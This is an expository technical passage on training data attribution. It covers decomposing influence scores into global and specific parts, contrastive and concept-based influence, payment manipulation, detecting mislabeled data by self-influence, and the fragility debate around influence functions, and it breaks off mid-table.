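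Suppose two queries have gradients (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The first entry represents something the queries share, such as the answer format, and the other two represent what is particular to each. Training examples A, B and C have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A's cosine with both queries is 0.89. B's is 0.45 with the first query and 0 with the second, while C's is 0 with the first and 0.45 with the second. A ranks first for both queries, although all three training gradients have a length of 1.

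### Splitting scores into global, group and specific parts

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured how much of an influence score is global. They fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. The models were MusicGen-S (0.4 billion trainable parameters), MusicGen-L (3.3 billion), InspireMusic-Base (0.5 billion) and InspireMusic-1.5B (1.5 billion). All four predict audio one token at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Each fine-tuned model then generated 480 pieces to serve as queries, five from each of eight prompts in each of 12 genres.

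They scored every segment for every piece with six methods: gradient dot product, gradient cosine, TracIn, LoGra, FactGraSS (which compresses gradients differently from LoGra) and TRAK, which weights projected gradients by their curvature. They also tried three variants of TRAK. Two use a smaller damping constant, which strengthens the curvature weighting, and the third averages scores from three fine-tuned models.

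Scores for different pieces can have very different sizes, so the first step is to standardize them. If I(i, t) is the score of segment i for piece t, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of that piece's scores over all segments, the standardized score is

s(i, t) = [I(i, t) − μₜ] / σₜ

This doesn't change the ranking for any piece. The global part is a segment's average score over all T pieces:

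global(i) = (1/T) · [s(i, 1) + … + s(i, T)]

After subtracting it, Han and colleagues sort the pieces into 12 clusters with similar patterns of remaining scores. The group part is the segment's average remaining score within a cluster c:

group(i, c) = average of s(i, t) − global(i) over the pieces t in c

What remains is the specific part:

specific(i, t) = s(i, t) − global(i) − group(i, c), where c is the cluster that contains t

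They calculate the global share of the scores by summing global(i)² over all segments and pieces and dividing by the sum of s(i, t)². They calculate the other two shares the same way, and the three add up to 1.

The earlier example has only two queries, so it needs no groups:

| Training example | Standardized score, query 1 | Standardized score, query 2 | Global part | Specific part, query 1 | Specific part, query 2 |
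|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 | −0.61 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| C | −1.22 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.61 |

The global share is 0.75. Once we subtract the global part, B ranks first for the first query and C for the second.

### The size of the global share

Averaging unrelated scores over 480 pieces would give a global share of about 0.002. Every method had a much larger share on every model.

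| Method | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| LoGra | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| FactGraSS | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| TRAK | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| TRAK, stronger weighting | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
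| TRAK, strongest weighting | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| TRAK, three models averaged | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

Replacing the dot product with the cosine left the global share almost unchanged. The methods that use curvature reduced it, and TRAK reduced it most. If most training gradients also have a large component along the shared direction, the curvature there is high, and the inverse matrix shrinks that component. In the example with A, B and C, a curvature of 4 along the first entry and 1 along the others would lower A's unnormalized score from 2 to 0.5, below B's score of 1 for the first query.

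A small global share doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because purely random scores would have a global share close to zero. TRAK's random projection adds some noise, most of which would count as specific.

The group shares ranged from 0.028 to 0.239, compared with about 0.02 for random clusters. It isn't clear what the clusters represent. Two pieces in the same cluster shared a genre with probability at most 0.201, compared with 0.081 by chance. The clusters matched three measures of how the pieces sound only slightly better than they matched genre.

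### Shared direction or long gradients

Earlier work explained the global influence of some training examples by their long gradients. Han and colleagues compared this explanation with one based on alignment, the cosine between a segment's gradient and the shared direction of the generated pieces' gradients. They computed that direction by scaling each piece's gradient to length 1 and averaging the results.

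The average had a length between 0.19 and 0.29. The length would be 1 if all the gradients pointed the same way and about 0 if they had nothing in common. Its square is the average cosine between two pieces' gradients, so that cosine was only about 0.04 to 0.08. Such a small overlap can still account for much of a score, because unrelated gradients in a network with hundreds of millions of parameters typically have cosines very close to zero.

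The rank correlation between global scores and alignment was 0.99 or 1.00 for the gradient dot product and cosine. This is nearly true by definition, because the average of an example's dot products with many queries equals its dot product with the average query, which points almost exactly in the shared direction. Han and colleagues acknowledge this. LoGra, FactGraSS and the versions of TRAK reweight the gradients first, so their correlations, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, are better evidence that global scores and alignment are related.

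Global scores correlated only weakly with gradient length, with coefficients between −0.09 and 0.18 for every method except TracIn, which reached 0.32. However, a long gradient makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative. Suppose two examples have gradients of length 10 and cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 with the shared direction, and two others have the same cosines but gradients of length 1. Their scores are 3, −3, 0.3 and −0.3. The long gradients produce the highest and lowest scores, but the correlation between score and length is zero.

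Comparing dot product with cosine avoids this problem and also suggests that gradient length matters little here. One likely reason is that each model's training segments all have the same number of tokens, so their gradients may vary less in length than those of web pages.

### Retraining without the global examples

A high global score could be an artifact of the method, so Han and colleagues tested whether these segments affect the model. They removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, a tenth of the data, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model again. They then compared the log-probability of all 480 pieces under this model and under one trained without 3,000 random segments.

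They tested the other two parts in a similar way. For the group part, they removed the top segments for one cluster and measured how much more log-probability fell for that cluster's pieces than for those of other clusters. For the specific part, they removed the top segments for the pieces from one prompt and compared those pieces with others in the same cluster. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token, multiplied by 1,000.

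| Part used to choose segments | MusicGen-S, dot product | MusicGen-S, TRAK | InspireMusic-1.5B, dot product | InspireMusic-1.5B, TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | −1.79 | −3.42 | −11.66 | −18.84 |
| Group | −1.15 | −3.13 | −7.46 | −9.98 |
| Specific | −5.89 | −7.23 | −9.83 | −11.80 |

The changes were also negative for the other two models. They are small per token, but ten seconds of MusicGen audio has 2,000 tokens, so a change of −1.79 lowers the log-probability of the whole clip by about 3.6.

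The segments with the highest global scores therefore help the model with its output in general. TRAK's global share was much smaller than the dot product's, but removing its top global segments had a larger effect, so the low share evidently doesn't mean that TRAK misses these segments.

Subtracting the global part discards real influence. This is reasonable when tracing where a particular melody came from, but not when identifying which data the model depends on most.

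### Subtracting the average score

If scores have the form g(q)ᵀH⁻¹g(z), we can remove the global part by changing only the query. Without standardization, subtracting an example's average score is the same as subtracting the average query gradient, ḡ, before scoring:

I(z, q) − average of I(z, q′) over all queries q′ = [g(q) − ḡ]ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

This requires no extra training gradients. Standardization only adds a weight for each query and a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

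The result depends on which queries are averaged. If they were all questions about French cities, texts that teach French geography would seem influential for every query, and subtracting the average would push them down the list. With a broader set of queries, the same texts would keep most of their scores.

Which segments have the highest specific scores also depends on how the pieces are grouped. Han and colleagues listed the top 50 segments for each piece twice, grouping the pieces first by genre and then by score cluster. About half of the 50 segments changed with the dot product, cosine and TracIn, and 20% to 36% changed with the other methods.

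### TrackStar's task-specific matrix

Chang and colleagues found that their prompts' gradients shared a direction when they traced facts in a language model using templated prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Even after they corrected for the curvature of the training gradients, the same passages, which largely imitated the template, still ranked high for many prompts.

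They therefore computed a second matrix from the gradients of the prompts and mixed the two:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_eval comes from the prompts and R_train from the training passages, and λ sets the mix of the two (it isn't a damping constant). A direction that many prompts share has a large value in R_eval, so the inverse of R shrinks it.

For example, suppose the template's direction has a value of 100 in R_eval, a direction specific to one fact has a value of 0.01, and both have a value of 1 in R_train. With λ = 0.9, R is 90.1 along the template's direction and 0.109 along the fact's. The inverse of R then gives the fact's direction about 830 times the weight of the template's. R_train alone would weight the two equally, and R_eval alone would give the fact's direction 10,000 times the weight. Chang and colleagues avoid using R_eval alone because it exaggerates directions that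 are rare among the prompts.

They chose λ so that the mixture would reduce the weight of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 dimensions. This gave a λ of 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4 web passages. The value for C4 is higher because its passages are longer and have larger gradients, so R_train would otherwise dominate the mixture.

In the Wikipedia search, replacing R_train with the mixture raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. The tail-patch result barely changed, rising from 0.87 to 0.90 percentage points. The mixture therefore mainly helped the search find sentences that state the fact.

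Chang and colleagues call the choice of what to play down "somewhat subjective". Any set of texts could define what counts as irrelevant, so R_eval doesn't have to come from the queries. A researcher with a single query and no wider task can use R_train alone.

### Comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one

Another way to cancel what queries share is to score two answers to the same prompt and subtract. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used this to find the training errors behind a model's mistakes. They took a wrong output, corrected it by hand with as few changes as possible, and looked for training examples that favor the wrong version:

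I(z, wrong) − I(z, right) = [g(wrong) − g(right)]ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

If the wrong answer has gradient (2, 1, 0) and the right one (2, 0, 1), the difference is (0, 1, −1). With the identity matrix as the Hessian, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores −1, so B is the likely source of the error.

The subtraction also fits the purpose better, because making a wrong summary less likely doesn't necessarily make the right one more likely. The model could produce many other summaries instead. In classification with two labels, lowering one probability always raises the other, so the subtraction adds little.

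Ladhak and colleagues tested the method by planting errors in a set of news summaries. In one case, they changed "London" to "Belfast" in 1,234 summaries, 0.6% of the data, and used five of the trained model's mistakes to search for the altered summaries. Their full method estimates influence from a few steps of further training, then trains a classifier on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples. Its area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect, was 96.4. Removing the contrast lowered this to 17.7. TracIn scored 2.1 alone and 86.8 with the contrast and the classifier.

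The method also worked on errors that Ladhak and colleagues hadn't planted. In 18% of its summaries, a model trained on New York Times summaries named a person who wasn't in the article. After they removed the 50,000 examples their method ranked highest and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5%. Removing the 50,000 that TracIn ranked highest left it at 18%.

The contrast matters more for some queries than for others. *Under the Influence* tested it on small language models trained from scratch. For facts, and for two of four grammar rules, scoring the correct sentence alone gave a ranking fairly similar to the one with the contrast. The contrast was essential for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative, and for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". Even with the contrast, at most 30% of the top ten sentences for reflexives contained the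 relevant construction in the model trained on the most text, though the share was higher for models trained on less. A simple word search with the contrast found the construction every time.

To use the contrast, someone has to know the correct answer and write a closely matched incorrect one. This is easy for a question about where a city is, but harder for a long essay or a piece of music.

### Measuring a concept instead of the loss

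The query's loss covers every token in an answer, including many that have nothing to do with the behavior of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measure of a single trait. They start with a vector v that tracks the trait in one of the model's layers. If a(q) is the activity of that layer for query q, the score becomes

∇[v · a(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

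where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Here a negative score means that training on z should strengthen the trait. The sign is the opposite of the one for a loss, because a helpful example raises the trait but lowers a loss.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and mentioning identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The themes that ordinary influence functions ranked highest in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. With a vector for "evil", the top themes included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

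Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the results. Concept-based scores separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary scores did. Computing them for 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary scores.

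The advantage was less clear on real conversations between people and an assistant. When Kowal and colleagues kept only a very small share of the data, ordinary influence functions did slightly better, though within the margin of error. The best method overall measured how strongly each training example activated the vector, without computing gradients.

A concept vector removes irrelevant content from a query, but it doesn't guarantee that different queries will return different examples. Every query about "evil" uses the same vector v, so their gradients may well have more in common than those of ordinary queries. This similarity is more useful for finding the data behind a general trait than for tracing one particular answer.

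### When scores decide payments

Global influence matters most when payments depend on influence scores. Some researchers, companies and music royalty organizations want AI developers to pay authors according to how much their work influenced each output. With ordinary influence scores, the same few works would earn part of every payment, whatever the model generated.

Han and colleagues suggest treating the parts as different kinds of contribution. The global part is more like a general fee for training on copyrighted work, which some legal scholars have proposed, than a royalty on a particular song. The specific part is closer to a royalty, but it depends on how the pieces are grouped, an apparently technical choice that could decide who gets paid. Han and colleagues don't propose a payment for the group part, because they don't know what the clusters represent.

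The developer can also change the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 11 million parameters on 20 books. They treated five as free to use and 15 as belonging to authors who had to be paid. For each generated character they checked, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training passages. At first, the paid authors received 72 cents of every dollar.

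Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on the authors' books while making it partly forget the free ones. They expected this to shorten the gradients of the authors' passages and lengthen those of the free passages, which would move payments toward the free books. The authors' income fell by 62.5% with TRAK and 16.7% with LoGra. Further training on the authors' books alone cut it by 9.1% with TRAK and 6.9% with LoGra. A developer can do this without seeing the scores or altering anyone's data, and both further training and partial forgetting have ordinary uses.

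With the larger cuts, the model's accuracy in predicting the next character of the authors' text fell from 68.1% to 48.4%, which few developers would accept. With weaker forgetting, accuracy was 58.0%, and the authors lost 35.8% with TRAK and 15.3% with LoGra. When another language model was used to identify which of the 20 books a passage sounded like, it was right more often after the change (82.1% instead of 67.4%). Keating and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still benefits from the authors' style, but it doesn't make up for the lost accuracy. They plan tests on larger models.

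Scores that ignore gradient length, such as gradient cosine, might resist this manipulation, though Keating and colleagues didn't test gradient cosine. Subtracting the global part would only partly prevent it, because a longer gradient also raises a passage's score for individual outputs. Data owners have an incentive to manipulate scores too. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which data suppliers raise their own payments by submitting examples that the model fits badly.

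### From music to text

Han and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models that generate music token by token. Their results probably carry over in part to language models, but gradient length matters more in text. Normalization made no difference in the music models, but without it, Chang and colleagues' search of C4 was almost useless. A text search may therefore have to correct for both long gradients and a direction that the gradients share.

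The shared direction in text also seems to depend more on the choice of queries. Kim and colleagues found that gradients from different question-answering tasks align only when the answers have the same kind of format. A mixed set of queries might therefore have several directions, each shared within one group of queries, and only a weak direction shared by all of them. If every query used the same template, the direction specific to that template would look global.

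Fine-tuning may also make the global share larger than it would be after pretraining. A model still adapting to a new music collection can learn general features from almost every segment, and these could affect all its outputs. Han and colleagues' method needs only a table of scores, so a researcher with stored gradients for a text corpus could check this without retraining a model.

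## Using high self-influence to find bad data

Influence functions tend to rank outliers as most influential, which makes them poor at explaining a model's answers but useful for cleaning data. If mislabeled examples get unusually large scores, a researcher can find them by ranking the training set by score and checking the top of the list by hand. The usual score is self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, because it doesn't require a query.

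### Why a wrong label has high self-influence

A correctly labeled example usually resembles many others with the same label, so the model would fit it about as well if it were left out of training. But the model has to memorize a wrong label, as Schioppa and colleagues put it, because it can't work the label out from similar examples.

Suppose ten training images are identical and should all have the label 0, but one has the label 1 by mistake. With the loss ½(prediction − label)², the best prediction for all ten is their average label, 0.1. The gradient is 0.1 for each correct image and −0.9 for the mislabeled one. The Hessian is 1, so the self-influence is the squared gradient, which is 0.01 for each correct image and 0.81 for the mislabeled one.

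### Finding planted errors

Koh and Liang tested this idea on 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They flipped the spam label on a random 10% of the training emails and trained a logistic regression model on the words in each email. They then worked down the ranked list as a human checker would, correcting every flipped label they reached. Across 40 repeats with different labels flipped, ranking by self-influence did better than ranking by training loss or checking in random order.

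Garima and colleagues made the errors more plausible. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which the classifier gave the highest probability, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracIn found more than 80% of the errors in the first 20% of its ranking, while ordinary influence functions found less than half. In a training set of 50,000 images, someone checking the first 10,000 would find over 4,000 errors with TracIn, compared with about 1,000 in random order.

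Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for both methods, so the comparison doesn't show how well influence functions would do with the whole network. TracIn probably also benefited from using earlier checkpoints. By the end of training, the network fit 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so the gradients for those mislabeled examples had become small.

Schioppa and colleagues measured how much this kind of overfitting matters. They changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits and trained a network with 800,000 parameters. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every error ranks above every correct label and about 0.2 for a random order.

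| Training | Influence function with LiSSA | TracIn, final checkpoint | TracIn, ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| 100 epochs | 0.436 | 0.399 | 0.721 |
| 100 epochs, with regularization | 0.873 | 0.979 | 0.990 |

Longer training ruined both methods that used only the final model. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, prevented most of the damage by making it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. The Hessian added little. LiSSA, which uses it, took 4,900 seconds to score the images, while the gradient product at the final checkpoint took 5 seconds and did nearly as well after 10 epochs.

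### Cleaning translation data

The Hessian mattered more for translation. Schioppa and colleagues took 4,096 German–English sentence pairs and shuffled the English sides of 256 of them. Self-influence identified the shuffled pairs with an average precision of 0.544 when computed with Arnoldi iteration, compared with 0.280 for random projections that ignored curvature. The average precision for Arnoldi iteration fell to 0.285 when it used only the last three layers of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation. The model had trained on the original pairs, so this experiment tested whether the scores could detect mismatches rather than errors the model had memorized.

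They then filtered 100 million sentence pairs from the web, where many translations are wrong or missing. They kept the pairs with the lowest self-influence, trained a new model on them, and measured its BLEU score, which compares a model's translations with human ones.

| Training data | Share kept | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 17.8 |
| Simple filtering rules | 14% | 22.6 |
| Lowest self-influence, Arnoldi iteration | 10% | 30.8 |
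| Lowest self-influence, Arnoldi iteration | 5% | 30.3 |
| Lowest self-influence, Arnoldi iteration | 1% | 19.6 |

Keeping only 1% of the data was too strict. The pairs with the lowest scores were accurate but very short, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland", and Schioppa and colleagues suspect these pairs were too simple to teach the model much. Using the scores to filter data already cleaned by a specialized filter, the winner of a 2018 filtering competition, raised BLEU from 36.3 to 37.4.

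### Results from 2025

Newer methods still have trouble on harder image datasets. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) give each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight in the score. They choose the weights that make the highest scores stand out most from the rest, so they don't need examples with known answers. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute.

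They tested the weights on 50,000 ImageNet photographs after corrupting 10% of the labels. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. A random order would score 0.5.

| Network | Method | Without learned weights | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.544 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.597 | 0.677 |
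| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.713 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.801 | 0.835 |

The weights helped in every case, but the results for ResNet-18 remained poor. Schioppa and colleagues' methods had reached an AUC of 0.98 or more on handwritten digits. One likely reason for the difference is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. This subset therefore has only about 50 images per class, so even a correct label has little support from other images.

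*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) addresses the problem of memorized labels. An ordinary influence function gives a score of zero to any example the model fits perfectly. The method starts with a different label for each example, taken from a version of the model that fits the example slightly worse. It then moves the label back to its actual value in small steps and adds up the influence along the way.

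With 1,000 training images and 10% of the labels flipped, this method had an AUC of 0.885 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.869 for ordinary influence functions. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.728 for TRAK. Yang and colleagues describe the results as similar. Each test had only 100 flipped labels, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Self-influence also finds naturally occurring errors. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the images in the original MNIST collection of handwritten digits by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous, including two labeled 3 that looked more like an 8.

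### Outlier gradient analysis

In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) drop the Hessian and look for training examples with unusual gradients. They point out that the query's gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example, so only the example's own gradient can separate harmful examples from helpful ones. They assume that most training examples help the model, in which case the harmful ones should form a small group of outliers among the gradients.

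The method computes a gradient for every training example, runs an outlier detector on the gradients, removes the most unusual examples and retrains the model. Chhabra and colleagues tried three detectors. Two measure the size of the gradient, one as the sum of its entries' absolute values (the L1 norm) and the other as its length (the L2 norm). The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients into two groups at a random value of a randomly chosen entry. An outlier usually ends up alone after a few splits.

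Ranking examples by gradient length is the same as ranking them by self-influence with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, because g(z)ᵀg(z) is the squared length. The isolation forest differs more from self-influence because it can also detect a gradient of ordinary length that points in an unusual direction.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that contain real labeling mistakes made by crowd workers. They removed 5% of the images, retrained the network and averaged its test accuracy over five runs. The column headings give the share of wrong labels.

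| Method used to choose images | CIFAR-10, 9% | CIFAR-10, 17% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Probability of the given label | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Self-influence with LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| Outlier gradients, L1 norm | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Outlier gradients, L2 norm | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
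| Outlier gradients, isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

An outlier detector had the highest accuracy in every column, but which of the three was best depended on how many labels were wrong. A researcher who doesn't know that number can't tell in advance which to use. The isolation forest was the most consistent, but it was only slightly more accurate than the label's probability, and no more accurate when 9% of the labels were wrong.

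The outlier detectors are much faster than self-influence with LiSSA. On CIFAR-10, they took 0.5 to 2.2 seconds, compared with 30 to 32 seconds. On CIFAR-100, they took 8 to 10 seconds instead of 95. These times are short partly because the method mostly uses gradients from the last layer.

Finding the errors doesn't guarantee a better model. On a small artificial dataset with 20 wrong labels among 250 points, both size-based detectors correctly classified 98% of the points as mislabeled or not. But removing the points they flagged lowered the model's test accuracy from 90% to 87%, while removing those flagged by the isolation forest raised it to 96%. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop means three more mistakes.

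### When self-influence beats training loss

Using training loss to look for wrong labels takes much less compute than using self-influence, because it requires only a forward pass for each example. Self-influence also requires a gradient and its product with the inverse Hessian. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence is better because it reflects how an example relates to the rest of the data, but they didn't compare the two.

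Logistic regression shows what the extra computation adds. If the model gives an example's label the probability p, the example's self-influence is

I(z, z) = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

The loss depends only on p, while self-influence also depends on xᵀH⁻¹x, which is large when few other examples have similar inputs. If this factor is about the same for every example, ranking by self-influence gives nearly the same order as ranking by loss.

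The difference matters when a model has partly learned a wrong label. Suppose a mislabeled email contains several rare words that the model has learned to connect with the wrong label, so its p is 0.5. Its xᵀH⁻¹x is 8. A correctly labeled but borderline email uses common words and has a p of 0.4 and an xᵀH⁻¹x of 2. The borderline email has the higher loss (0.92 compared with 0.69), but the mislabeled one has the higher self-influence (2.0 compared with 0.72). This may be why self-influence beat training loss in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, since many words appear in only a few emails.

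If the model has fully memorized the wrong label, p is close to 1 and both measures are close to zero. Self-influence is therefore most useful when a model can fit a wrong label only partly.

Evidence from neural networks more often favors training loss over self-influence. Chhabra and colleagues compared self-influence with the probability of the given label, p, which ranks examples in the same order as training loss because the cross-entropy loss is −log p. Self-influence led to higher accuracy than this ranking when 9% of the labels were wrong, but to lower accuracy in the other three cases. Its one success depended on how many images they removed. Removing 5% by self-influence gave an accuracy of 92.07%, but the four other amounts they tried, from 2.5% to 12.5%, gave between 91.32% and 91.72%. Ranking by the label's probability gave 91.38%, though they tested it only with 5% removed.

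Last-layer gradients provide little information beyond the loss. The last layer's gradient is d aᵀ, where d is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, and a is the layer's input. The gradient's length is the length of d times the length of a, so unless a varies a lot in length, ranking images by gradient length mostly ranks them by how wrong the prediction is.

Training loss is therefore a sensible place to start, preferably from a model that hasn't yet memorized its data. Self-influence is worth the extra computation for small or well-regularized models with many rare features, or when the gradients are already stored.

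### Rare but correct examples

A rare example has little support from other data even if its label is correct, so it can rank as high as a mislabeled one. When Schioppa and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by self-influence, the top tenth contained mislabeled images, but also ambiguous ones and cluttered scenes with several objects.

Koh and Liang's study of hospital patients shows how deleting such examples could harm a model. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the young children from the data. Three of those four had returned, and the model made many mistakes on other children. For one such mistake, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This measured their influence on another patient rather than self-influence, but they stood out for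 the same reason. Their records were correct, and deleting them would have left the model with no data about young children.

Whether to delete high-scoring examples automatically depends on how much of the data is bad. Automatic deletion worked for the web translations, most of which were poor. ImageNet is much cleaner, and Schioppa and colleagues note that Feldman and Zhang had lowered a model's test accuracy by removing the images it had to memorize. In a clean dataset, having a person check each example first is safer.

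### Systematic labeling errors

Self-influence fails when many similar examples have the same wrong label, because they support one another. This could happen if an annotator misunderstood the instructions or a program assigned the wrong label to a whole category. In the example with ten identical images, the scores change as follows when more of them are mislabeled:

| Wrong labels among ten images | Self-influence of a mislabeled image | Self-influence of a correct image |
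|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The scores can't separate the two groups when five labels are wrong, and when nine are wrong, the only correctly labeled image looks like the mistake. Training loss doesn't help, because in this example it is always half the self-influence. Outlier gradient analysis has the same weakness, since it assumes that harmful examples are a small minority.

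Most experiments with planted errors avoid this problem by choosing the wrong labels at random. Yang and colleagues say that their approach relies on mislabeled examples differing from one another. The errors that Garima and colleagues planted were more systematic, because similar images probably received the same wrong label, but correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones nine to one. High detection rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well self-influence detects errors that affect most of a category.

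We can find such errors with a few examples whose labels we trust. Suppose nine of the ten images are mislabeled, so the model predicts 0.9. We use another copy of the image, correctly labeled 0, as the query, and its gradient is 0.9. Each mislabeled image has a gradient of −0.1 and an influence score of −0.09, which marks it as harmful, while the correctly labeled image has a score of 0.81 and is marked as helpful.

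Ladhak and colleagues searched in a similar way for news summaries in which "London" had been replaced with "Belfast". The altered summaries reinforced one another, but the researchers found nearly all of them using only a few corrected mistakes.

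## Testing influence scores by retraining

To clean a dataset, a researcher only needs scores that rank bad examples near the top. An influence score is also meant to predict the effect of removing an example, which researchers can check directly by removing the data and retraining the model. For neural networks, the results of these tests have ranged from no correlation to close agreement, depending on how much data the researchers removed and what they compared the scores with.

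### The fragility dispute

Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. In their most controlled experiments, on the iris data, they used the exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, deleted one of the examples with the highest influence scores, and continued training for another 7,500 steps. They compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on the test flower that the network fitted worst.

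For a small network, the rank correlation was 0.97 when it was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it was trained without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making a network eight layers deep also lowered it considerably. The largest curvature grew with depth, which may have made the formula's straight-line estimate less accurate. The results depended heavily on the choice of query, and on ImageNet even the retraining results were noisy.

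In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano and colleagues re-examined these experiments and concluded that the validation procedures might cause the apparent fragility. The iris test shows one possible problem. The Hessian had no inverse without weight decay, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. Damping changes what the formula estimates, but they retrained the model without a matching penalty.

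### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions do badly in these tests mainly because they answer a different question. The quantity they approximate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters where training stopped, and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output for training input xᵢ. For the deletion of an example z, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimize

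(1/n) · Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the training data. The second raises the loss on z, which cancels z's contribution to the training objective. The third is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above the tangent line at the current output yₛ:

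D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − ∇L(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

For the squared-error loss, this simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)². The first term then trains the network on its own current predictions instead of the labels, so the network changes only in response to the deletion.

To see how the PBRF differs from retraining, suppose we train θ to fit the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, but stop early at θ = 3. If we delete the 10 and train to the end, θ falls to 2.5, a change of −0.5. Finishing the training raises θ by 1, and the deletion lowers it by 1.5. The PBRF with λ = 0 excludes the extra training and gives a change of −1.75, while the influence function predicts −1.4.

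For the number 4, retraining even moves θ in the opposite direction from the PBRF and the influence function's prediction. The other four numbers also have a mean of 4, so retraining raises θ by 1 entirely because of the extra training. The PBRF lowers θ by 0.25, and the influence function predicts a fall of 0.2.

Bae and colleagues divide the difference between leave-one-out retraining and an influence estimate into five parts:

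| Part | What changes |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the initial ones |
| Proximity gap | The damping penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | The network's current predictions replace the training labels |
| Linearization error | A straight-line estimate replaces the actual minimum |
| Solver error | An approximate solver replaces the exact inverse |

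They measured how much each part changed the model's outputs on the training data, for models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. The first three parts made up most of the difference in every neural network. The last two, which separate influence functions from the PBRF, were usually at least ten times smaller. For the transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

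Weight decay reduced all five parts, which fits the iris results. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error. However, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

They also compared influence estimates for a query's loss with the actual changes in that loss after deleting random training examples and retraining. The table shows the rank correlations between the two for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits.

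| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
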